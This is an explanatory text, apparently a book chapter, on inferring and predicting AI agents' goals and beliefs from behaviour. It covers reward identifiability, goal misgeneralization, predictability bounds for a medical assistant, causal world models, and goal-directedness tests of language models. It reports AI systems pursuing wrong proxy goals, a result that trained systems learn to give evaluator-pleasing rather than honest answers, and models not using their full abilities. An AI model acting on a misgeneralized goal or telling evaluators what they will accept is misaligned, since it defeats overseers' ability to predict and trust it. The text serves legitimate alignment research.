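For example, let Φ be the number of keys the agent holds, and ignore discounting. Shaping goal A then gives a goal that adds 1 to the reward when the agent picks up a key, subtracts 1 when it uses the key, and subtracts 1 for each key left over at the end. An agent with this goal may seem to care about keys, but it fetches them only when it needs them to open chests, and it leaves them alone when there is a lever. Goal B never takes back the reward for a key, so it leads to different behaviour.

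Optimal behaviour in a single environment narrows down the reward function much less than this. Skalse and colleagues show that we can build any other reward function with the same optimal policies in three steps. We give every state any value, set the rewards so that each action that was optimal before achieves exactly that value, and make every other action fall short by any amount. Goals A and B have the same optimal policies in the two-key maze, but not once we add the lever.

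### Two rooms and a new action

A small example shows that an agent's response to a new action can depend heavily on details of its goal that we couldn't observe. An agent moves between two rooms, left and right. In either room it can rest, for a reward of 0, or jump, which lands it in each room half the time. One possible goal gives a reward of 1 for landing in either room. Another gives 3 for landing on the right and −1 for landing on the left. A jump is worth 1 on average under both goals, so an agent with either goal would always jump. It would also give up the same amount of reward to be allowed to jump, so we couldn't tell the goals apart that way either.

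Now we add a walking action, which always takes the agent from either room to the room on the right but subtracts 0.5 from its reward. Walking is worth 0.5 under the first goal, so the agent keeps jumping, and 2.5 under the second, so the agent always walks.

More generally, suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 + x for landing on the right and 1 − x for landing on the left. A jump is worth 1 whatever x is, and walking is worth 0.5 + x. Since x can be any number, a goal can fit everything the agent did before and give walking any value. Even perfect knowledge of the agent's earlier behaviour therefore puts no limit on how much it might value the new action.

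Skalse and colleagues prove this for any environment. Whatever the true reward function is, we can find another that gives each action exactly the same value in the training environment but has any average reward we choose for every state and action whose effects change in a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the same result. Adding an action is such a change, because we can treat it as an action that used to do nothing and now has an effect.

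The theorem requires that the reward can depend on where the agent ends up, as it does in the two rooms. If the reward could depend only on the current state and action, we could not shift reward between outcomes in this way. However, an action that nobody has seen the agent take could still have any reward.

This weakens one of the hopes for inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learned reward function remains useful when the new setting differs only mildly, for example by having extra states. That may often be true in practice, since the theorem shows only that misleading goals exist, not that agents are likely to have them. But the reason to expect it has to come from something other than the agent's behaviour.

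Training has the same weakness, because the reward an agent receives is consistent with many goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ sharply in some other one. If training can produce any capable agent that does best in the training situations, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

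The remedy in both cases is to observe the agent in more varied environments. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's result that this can reduce the ambiguity when actions have different effects across the environments. Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments. Adding the lever is a small change of this kind.

### A goal that nobody listed

Suppose the agent has goal C, which gives a reward of 1 for each chest it opens with a key. In the original maze it fetches both keys and opens two chests, as agents with the other two goals do. But pulling the lever at the start would leave no closed chests to use its keys on, so it doesn't pull the lever until it has used both keys. Agents with either of the goals we listed would pull the lever at once, so the prediction that seemed safest is wrong. Reversing the layout would not have revealed the mistake, because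 with four keys and two chests an agent with goal C behaves like one with goal A.

Langosco and colleagues faced this problem with their own agents. They say that other objectives could explain the behaviour they saw. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right, though their further experiments supported moving right. They also found that the system's actor and critic had learned different proxies for the intended goal, so even a list that includes the right goals can mislead if we assume the whole system has only one of them.

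Objects that are merely useful in training are obvious candidates for the agent's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collects apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had met situations with no monsters, behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent.

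An agent's training history can also help us decide which candidate goals are likely. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. Afterwards, they let each agent choose between two objects, using 276 pairs that included colours and shapes it had never seen.

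The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After training on the second object, the agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features. An analyst who looked only at the last stage of training would therefore miss part of what these agents valued. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts such preferences from the training history alone, with good accuracy.

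It is less clear how far these patterns extend beyond the mazes where they appeared. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more. The two experiments used different objects and training, and generalising from either one would have given the wrong prediction for the other.

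An agent's beliefs also make its goal harder to infer, because an agent with goal A that thinks the lever is broken would fetch the keys, just as an agent with goal B would. Inverse reinforcement learning generally takes the environment as given, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports no method that infers both an agent's beliefs and its goal from its policy alone.

We know our list is incomplete if the agent does something that no candidate would do, such as leaving the lever alone at first. But the list may be incomplete even if one of its candidates fits every test, since by the argument about the two rooms there is always another goal that fits all the results so far and differs on the next new action. To predict anything, we have to limit what the goal may depend on. If we assume that it depends only on the number of keys the agent collects, the number of chests it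 opens and the cost of fetching, we can use a few tests with the lever to predict what the agent will do with many other options. That assumption also rules out goal C before we run any tests, because goal C depends on how the chests were opened.

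## A medical assistant whose beliefs are uncertain

With the maze agent, we were unsure about the goal but assumed that the agent knew what the lever does. An analyst can also know what an agent wants but not what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem using an AI medical assistant that chooses treatments. The analyst has a record of what the assistant did and what happened to its patients, and wants to predict how the assistant would act in a situation that the record doesn't cover.

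### Five types of patient

The assistant gives each patient treatment 0 or treatment 1 and earns a utility of 1 if the patient recovers. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which the example simplifies to a variable Z that is 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. The table shows each type's blood pressure and which treatments work.

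| Type | Z | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so an assistant that knows these rates gives treatment 1. The analyst can learn both rates only if the assistant tried both treatments for a while, because if it had given treatment 1 from the start, there would be no record of what treatment 0 does.

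Bellot and colleagues represent the assistant's beliefs by an internal model, a causal model of the same kind we have used for environments. A belief is any probability that follows from this model. They claim only that the assistant acts as if it contained such a model, not that it contains one in any recognisable form.

The assistant is *grounded* if, for each decision it could take, its internal model gives every combination of outcomes the same probability as the real environment does. For example, a grounded assistant believes that 20% of patients would have Z = 1 and recover if everyone got treatment 0. Groundedness is a reasonable assumption about a system trained for a long time in an environment, but it covers only that environment.

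### Two sets of beliefs that fit the record

Suppose the assistant starts seeing patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to Z = 1. The assistant knows about the drug and can adapt to it, so this is a mechanism intervention. Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so nothing changes for them. But there is no record of how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when Z = 1, so a grounded assistant could believe anything about those responses.

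Bellot and colleagues give two internal models, A and B, that fit the whole record. In model A, once Z is 1 for everyone, treatment 1 cures every type except type 2, and treatment 0 cures only type 4. An assistant with this model gives treatment 1 and expects to cure 80% of patients. In model B, treatment 0 cures every type except type 1, and treatment 1 cures only types 1 and 4. An assistant with this model gives treatment 0 and also expects to cure 80%.

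In the paper's example, model A is correct. An assistant with model B would therefore cure 20% of the new patients when it could have cured 80%, even though it never made a mistake in its original setting.

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference in expected utility that the agent itself assigns to them:

$$\Delta_{d>d^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d), c] - \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d^*), c]$$

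Here $\widehat{M}$ is the agent's internal model, σ is the change in the environment, c is what the agent observes before deciding, and Y is its utility. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.6 in model A and −0.4 in model B.

An agent is *weakly predictable* if we can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better in every internal model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability is often enough for safety, since we may only need to know that the agent won't take a particular dangerous action.

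To test whether we can rule out a treatment, we look for the smallest gap that any model allows. With Z set to 1, treatment 1 certainly cures types 1 and 4, and may or may not cure the other three, so its success rate lies between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 certainly cures type 4 and certainly fails for type 1, so its success rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest gaps are therefore

$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8$$

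Both are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. The record does tell us something, since without it both figures would be −1.

These bounds cover every model that fits, however implausible. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation, and contrast their approach with that of Bengio and colleagues, who weight each theory by its probability given the data. A doctor who thought model B was absurd could make a firmer prediction, but that prediction would depend on the doctor's judgement of what the assistant is likely to have learned.

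### Letting the assistant prescribe the drug

Bellot and colleagues consider a drug that the patients already take. We can extend their calculation by letting the assistant decide whether to prescribe the drug. Its best result without the drug is 0.6, from treatment 1. We can also add a model C, in which types 2, 3 and 5 never recover once Z is 1, whichever treatment they get. This model fits the record just as well as A and B.

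| Internal model | Drug with treatment 0 | Drug with treatment 1 | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | Prescribes the drug with treatment 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | Prescribes the drug with treatment 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | Gives treatment 1 without the drug |

Assistants with the same goal and record would use the new action in two different ways or not at all. We can rule out only treatment 0 without the drug, because the assistant knows that treatment 1 without the drug is better.

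The record still limits how much the drug could matter. Combined with treatment 1, it could raise the success rate from 0.6 to 1 or lower it to 0.4. It can't lower the rate further because type 2 is the only type with Z = 0 that treatment 1 cures, so it is the only type for which the drug could prevent a cure. If treatment 1 had failed for type 2 as well, adding the drug to treatment 1 could never lower the success rate, and we could predict that the assistant would see no risk in prescribing it.

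We can predict much less if the assistant gains a treatment 2 that nobody has tried. Its internal model can give treatment 2 any success rate from 0 to 1 and still fit the record. The assistant will use treatment 2 if it believes the rate is above 0.6, and otherwise keep giving treatment 1. We can't rule out either choice from its past behaviour. We could predict more about the drug because it acts through blood pressure, and the record includes patients who already had the blood pressure that the drug produces.

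In the two-room example, we couldn't predict the use of a new action because the goal was uncertain. Here we know the goal exactly but still can't make the prediction.

### When behaviour is enough

Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for an environment change that sets some variables to known values z. For each decision d, let $a_d$ be the probability in the record that c and z occur together, $b_d$ the probability that z does not occur, and $r_d$ the average utility when c and z both occur. A grounded agent that observes c is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, d and d\*, for which

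$$\frac{r_d\,a_d}{a_d+b_d} \;>\; \frac{r_{d^*}\,a_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}$$

We can then rule out d\*. Every term comes from the record. The first fraction is the worst result d could have after the change, and the second is the best result d\* could have. If the condition fails, there are always two internal models that fit the record and rank the decisions in opposite orders.

If the agent observes nothing before deciding, both denominators equal 1. Among patients who already had Z = 1, we count how many more treatment 1 cures than treatment 0 and divide by the total number of patients. The condition requires this lead to be larger than the share of patients who did not have Z = 1. In the example, the lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the difference is again −0.4.

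Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and that those cured by treatment 1 made up 70% of all patients, and those cured by treatment 0 made up 30%. The smallest gap would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so we could rule out treatment 0 for patients on the drug. Prediction is therefore easiest when a change gives everyone something that most already had.

Predictions about a particular group of patients are harder. Suppose 80 patients in 100 have Z = 1, and 10 of those 80 have a rash, which the assistant can see. Treatment 1 cures all 10 and treatment 0 cures none. If the 20 patients who had Z = 0 were given the drug, they might also get a rash, and we don't know how they would respond to either treatment. In the worst case for treatment 1, all 20 get a rash and only treatment 0 cures them, so treatment 1 cures 10 of the 30 patients with a rash and treatment 0 cures 20. We therefore can't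 rule out treatment 0 for patients with a rash.

Observing the agent in more than one setting can help predict its choice in a new one. Suppose every patient in a new hospital will take two drugs, but only 20% of the assistant's ordinary patients took both. Treatment 1 cured all the patients who took both and treatment 0 cured none of them, so the smallest possible gap between treatments 1 and 0 is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Suppose the assistant is also grounded in a hospital where everyone took the first drug and 70% chose to take the second. Patients who took both drugs and recovered made up 60% of all patients there under treatment 1 and 10% under treatment 0. The smallest possible gap is now 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive, so we can rule out treatment 0.

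Bellot and colleagues prove that adding a setting of this kind never weakens the bounds. The strongest prediction may combine settings, taking the worst case for one treatment from one hospital and the best case for the other treatment from a second hospital.

### A change that nobody specifies

Often an agent learns that something has changed but not how. Suppose the assistant hears only that blood pressure is determined differently in its new hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that in that case we can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains.

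For example, the assistant might believe that the change has reversed the blood pressure of all five types, so that types 1 and 4 now have Z = 0 and the others have Z = 1. There is no record of any type with its reversed blood pressure, so the assistant could believe that treatment 1 now cures everyone and treatment 0 cures no one, or the opposite. The preference gap can therefore take any value from −1 to 1.

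Some information about the new setting restores part of the bound. In the paper's example, the assistant moves to an older population where 90% of patients have Z = 1, up from 40%. It knows the new percentage but not the reason for it. For patients with Z = 1, the smallest gap is about −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and stays at −1 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. If the percentage were 100%, these gaps would return to −0.4 and −0.8. The general formula here is not exact, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

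### Imperfect beliefs, choices and goals

Real systems don't meet the assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. They return to the case where all the patients take the drug.

If the assistant's beliefs about its original environment are only roughly right, more internal models become possible. The believed probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, so a model may put up to 0.1 of the probability on the wrong outcomes. In the paper, sampling such models gives estimates of −0.55 and −0.88 for the smallest gaps. We can also calculate the exact values. Treatment 1's guaranteed success rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and treatment 0's best possible rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the first gap is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The same reasoning gives −0.9 for the other gap.

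An assistant may also fail to choose the better option when the difference is small. We can then rule out a decision only if another is better by more than some margin λ. In the example with two drugs, the smallest gap was 0.2, which would no longer be enough if the assistant reliably noticed only differences above 0.25.

The assistant may also have learned a proxy for its intended goal, such as its own idea of health instead of the measurement its designers use. Bellot and colleagues assume that when the measurement shows a recovery, the assistant counts the patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. With the drug, treatment 1 is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the assistant. Treatment 0 could be worth up to 1, because nothing limits how often the assistant counts an uncured patient as healthy. The smallest possible gap between the treatments is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 in this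 case, and −0.82 in the other. With no assumption about agreement, both gaps fall to −1, the lowest possible value, so the record is useless for bounding them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects in a footnote that this covers only proxies that stay correlated with the real utility when the environment changes. The calculation needs somewhat less, since the proxy and the real utility have to agree only for patients whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. But the objection is right about harder cases, because an assistant that switched to another goal whenever it noticed a change would not obey the bound. An analyst also can't measure how well the proxy agrees with the designers' goal, because the record contains only the designers' measurement.

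The framework assumes unlimited data and no feedback loops, so its predictions might be wrong for an assistant that keeps adjusting a dose in response to its effects. It also assumes that the agent weighs expected utility. An assistant trained never to prescribe anything harmful, whatever the expected benefit, might refuse the drug even with model A.

### What a causal diagram adds

The models that fit the record differ because a patient's unseen type affects both blood pressure and recovery. If we knew that no hidden factor affected both, we could expect patients whose blood pressure the drug had set to 1 to recover at the same rates as patients who already had Z = 1. Among patients who already had Z = 1, treatment 1 cured all and treatment 0 cured half. The gap between the two treatments would then be exactly 0.5, which excludes models A, B and C. An assistant that could prescribe the drug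 would combine it with treatment 1 and achieve a success rate of 1.

Bellot and colleagues work out the bounds for a weaker assumption, that patients who are alike in some third variable W have no other hidden factor in common. Suppose W is kidney function, and half the patients with Z = 1 have good kidneys and half have poor ones. Treatment 1 cures all of them, while treatment 0 cures 75% of those with good kidneys and 25% of those with poor kidneys. We don't know how many patients would have good kidneys if everyone took the drug, since blood pressure may affect the kidneys. But the share must be between 20% and 80%, because the 40% of patients who already had Z = 1 would stay as they are. Treatment 0 would therefore cure between 35% and 65% of patients, compared with bounds of 20% to 80% from the record alone. The smallest gap for treatment 1 is now 0.35, so we can rule out treatment 0.

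A correct causal diagram is not enough to predict what the assistant will do, because the assistant acts on its own beliefs. An analyst who knows that the drug is harmless can still make the wrong prediction if they haven't established that the assistant believes this too. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the assistant about the causal structure so that it can update its internal model.

### Why assume an internal model at all?

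The bounds assume that the agent acts on a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give one reason to expect this. They prove that if an agent makes good decisions after any of a large class of changes to its environment, then anyone who knew what it would do after each change could reconstruct the causal relationships behind its utility.

Their method is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an assistant decides whether to give an antibiotic. It earns 1 for treating an infected patient, −1 for treating an uninfected one and 0 for doing nothing. We want to know how likely it thinks infection is on a certain ward. Call this probability p. We tell the assistant that a share q of its patients come from the ward, that the rest are certainly uninfected, and that it can't tell them apart. Treating a patient is then worth

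$$q(2p-1) - (1-q) = 2pq - 1$$

so the assistant starts treating when q passes 1/(2p). If it starts at 62.5%, then p is 0.8. (If p is below one half, it never starts, and we mix in patients who are certainly infected instead.) We then ask about the same ward after a single change. If artificially lowering patients' fevers leaves p at 0.8 but isolating a carrier reduces it, then in the assistant's model the carrier causes infection and fever doesn't.

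The theorem requires the agent to choose the best policy after every possible mixture of *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The agent knows which change has occurred, and its utility function is known. Its decision must have no effect on the environment, which excludes the recommender and the delivery robot. Richens and Everitt think they could drop this last condition, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a partial extension. The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as those where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

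If the agent's policy is slightly worse than the best one, we recover an approximate causal model that may omit weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose good policies after such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment and must make good decisions without experimenting on them.

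This theorem best supports Bellot and colleagues' assumption when their bounds are least needed. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions exactly has learned the true causal model. For the medical assistant, the true model is A, so we could predict the assistant's decisions by studying the drug, without asking what the assistant believes. Models B and C describe assistants that are competent where they learned but would fail elsewhere, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such assistants have a complete causal model.

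The theorem also doesn't give us a way to make predictions. To reconstruct the model, we would have to know what the agent does after every change, which is what we were trying to predict.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Here a world model means the probability P of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. We can then recover each probability from its choices with an error of at most

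$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle 51 steps and 0.053 for one that can handle 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 that can handle 501 steps must still have the information to predict such an event to within 0.1.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. For example, we could let the mouse on the ice choose between slipping at most k times in 50 attempts and slipping more than k times. If its choice changes when k is about 12, its policy reflects a slipping probability of about one quarter.

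Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at the rate we would expect from the theorem.

They also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need no such model, and that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from these agents' policies. So we have less reason to assume that a system optimising only its next outcome has a world model. The medical assistant makes one decision per patient, so we can learn little about it from this theorem.

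Richens and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their result requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, but the medical assistant can't see a patient's type. The result shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't determine which of two variables in the same state causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The assistant with the new drug doesn't know whether blood pressure affects recovery, which it needs to know to decide.

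Bellot and colleagues also cite Halpern and Piermont's theorem that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had a causal model. This supports describing the agent as having one, but such a description doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. Richens and colleagues point out that we can sometimes fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random.

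The method can be adapted to find an agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. If we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. But we must be able to give the agent many different goals, and it must pursue each one as instructed.

### Asking the agent or looking inside

Some beliefs don't show in behaviour at all. Bellot and colleagues use counterfactual fairness, from the grade predictor example, to consider whether an agent believes its decisions are fair. They compare the utility the agent expects for a person with the utility it believes the same person would have had as a member of another group. If half the people in a group get a good outcome, this difference can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 in the agent's model. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so behaviour can never show that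 an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm, which is the share of patients the agent believes would have recovered with the other treatment but not with the one it gives. Treatment 1 harms no one with Z = 1, because it cures them all. Among the other patients, treatment 0 cures a group that makes up 20% of all patients, and treatment 1 fails a group that makes up 40%. Treatment 1 harms the patients who are in both groups. A grounded assistant may believe that the groups don't overlap or that the second contains the first, so the share it believes treatment 1 harms can be anywhere from 0% to 20% of all patients.

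Bellot and colleagues leave a system's answers about its own beliefs out of their analysis, because we may not be able to trust that what a system says matches what it will do. Training the assistant to answer honestly is also difficult. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if training rewards answers an evaluator judges to be correct, and the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will learn to give the answers the evaluator would accept. A system may learn to do this even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, and its answers will then differ from honest ones only on questions that the evaluator gets wrong. For example, doctors can check the assistant's answers about the original patients, but not its answer about what treatment 2 would do.

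This result applies to training whose feedback depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out reading an agent's beliefs from its internal workings. The paper names feedback from interpretability tools as a subject for future work. Some evidence already suggests that reading beliefs this way can work. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. When they changed that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training.

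In Othello, researchers know which board positions to look for, but with other systems they must assume what the relevant variables are or find them by other means. The impossibility paper assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, and questions whether honesty has a clear meaning when they don't. Richens and colleagues add that a tool trained to find a representation may have learned some of the information itself, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the tool. An analyst looking for the medical assistant's beliefs about the drug would also need to find what it expects for types 2, 3 and 5 with Z = 1, and there are no real outcomes to check that against.

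## Language models that do not use all their abilities

Even if we knew the medical assistant's goal and beliefs, we would still have to assume that it chooses the treatment it believes is best. Language models often don't act this way. A model may be able to do something useful and still not do it, and an analyst who assumes that it acts optimally will then wrongly predict that it uses that option.

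Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this shortfall. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{attainable score} - \text{random score}}$$

All three scores are averages. The random score comes from choosing actions at random, and the attainable score is the best that any policy could reach with the model's abilities.

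Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, which are 5, 5, 5.5, 8 and 9 cm high. A random pair is 13 cm high on average and the best pair is 17 cm. Other tests show that the model can measure well enough to find the best pair, but its towers average 15 cm. Its goal-directedness is (15 − 13)/(17 − 13) = 0.5. If a second model measured so badly that it could average at most 15 cm, it would score 1 with the same towers. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

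### Building towers

In the experiments, the model gives one command at a time, such as to measure a block or stack it on another, and a program replies with the result. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. Each reading of a block's height has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The instructions explain that readings are noisy, that repeating them helps, and that the model can take as many as it likes. There are four tasks:

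- *Information gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: solve the same problem and then build the towers. A random action replaces the model's own 20% of the time, and a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the program's replies 20% of the time.
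- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and his co-authors tested each step separately. They had it estimate the height of one block, list the ways of dividing the blocks, work out the tower heights for a given division, pick the best division from a list, and build a specified tower. They then simulated an agent that did each step of the full task as well as the model did in these tests. For information gathering, the simulation takes the true heights, adds errors like those the model made when it had only one block to measure, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest, and records the true height of the tower they make.

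In March and April 2025, the researchers queried eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because those models often made up the program's replies.

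Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was small enough to be due to chance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but these two still had very high goal-directedness because they built towers as well in the full task as they did when told to build them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told to, but did no better than the others in the full task.

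### Readings the models didn't take

The models often fell short because they took too few readings. All of them took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead with a poor pair of towers without doing so.

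Suppose two of the blocks are 8 and 9 cm high. If the model takes one reading of each, the shorter block will seem taller about 20% of the time. With four readings of each, this happens about 5% of the time. Further readings therefore have value of information, and the model loses nothing by taking them, so we would predict that it does.

If readings carried no penalty, an optimal agent would never stop measuring. No useful assistant behaves like that, which suggests that the diagram leaves something out. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If each reading carries a small penalty, stopping early may be the best policy, and we may have described the model's goal wrongly. As with the maze agent, we can't always distinguish an agent that pursues our candidate goal badly from one that pursues a slightly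 different goal well.

The number of readings alone doesn't show that a model is wasting its ability. To build the tallest tower, it only needs to know which blocks are tallest, so a block that is clearly short needs only one reading. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two blocks that seemed tallest four times each and the other two once each, and built the best tower. But most models took fewer readings and also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed.

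A longer conversation can also make a model perform worse. To check for this, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the one in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the full task themselves, so length is not the main reason they do worse on the full task. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

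The wording of the instructions had some effect, as it did in the shutdown tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it stayed far below the level the simulation predicted.

### Disputes over the measure

The score would help us predict behaviour with a new option only if it carried over from one task to another. There is some evidence that it does. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, apart from some of the Gemini models, in a similar order on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. But all these tests involve blocks, and Everitt and his co-authors say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

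The calculation also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is careless when it measures a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A score of 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model is doing its best.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They mainly criticise an earlier measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well we can predict an agent's decisions by supposing that it maximises a given utility. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest for wanting cheese, and one that always takes the single best route to the cheese scores highest. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and random wandering looks the same as seeking cheese. The measure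 also depends on ability, since a mouse with no sense of smell may wander however much it wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing an agent with its own abilities could in theory avoid some of these problems.

Their other objection applies to both measures. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and neither measure gives us a way to choose which of these to test. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. A good fit may be enough for prediction, as long as it still holds when we add an option. If we add bread to the maze, a mouse that wants any food will behave differently from one that wants only cheese.

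### A key that opens nothing

The block tests compare a model's performance with the best it could achieve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examines a model's internal representations to identify its beliefs when it makes a mistake. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to move one square at a time to a goal on a grid. The model could see the whole grid, so it did not need to gather information.

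They varied the grid from 7 to 15 squares per side and the walls from none to a full maze. The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. When they reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no statistically significant change. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of a particular layout.

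Arghal and colleagues then put a locked door in front of the goal and a key elsewhere on the grid. The diagram has a directed path from the model's moves through the key to reaching the goal, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the key. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Removing the door removed that path, and an optimal agent would then have ignored the key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Here incentive analysis fails in the opposite direction, because the model uses an option that does not help it reach the goal.

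In a third layout, two routes to the goal were equally short and the key was on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Since an optimal agent could take either route, this preference is not a mistake, and incentive analysis does not predict it.

To find out what the model believed, the researchers trained probes, which are small neural networks, to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average but was less reliable about walls. When a move was wrong on the real grid, it was right on the decoded grid 57.9% of the time on average, so many of the mistakes may have come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of effort. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since there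 are only four moves to choose from. The researchers also had little success changing the model's moves by editing its activations, so they have not shown that the model acts on the information the probes decoded.

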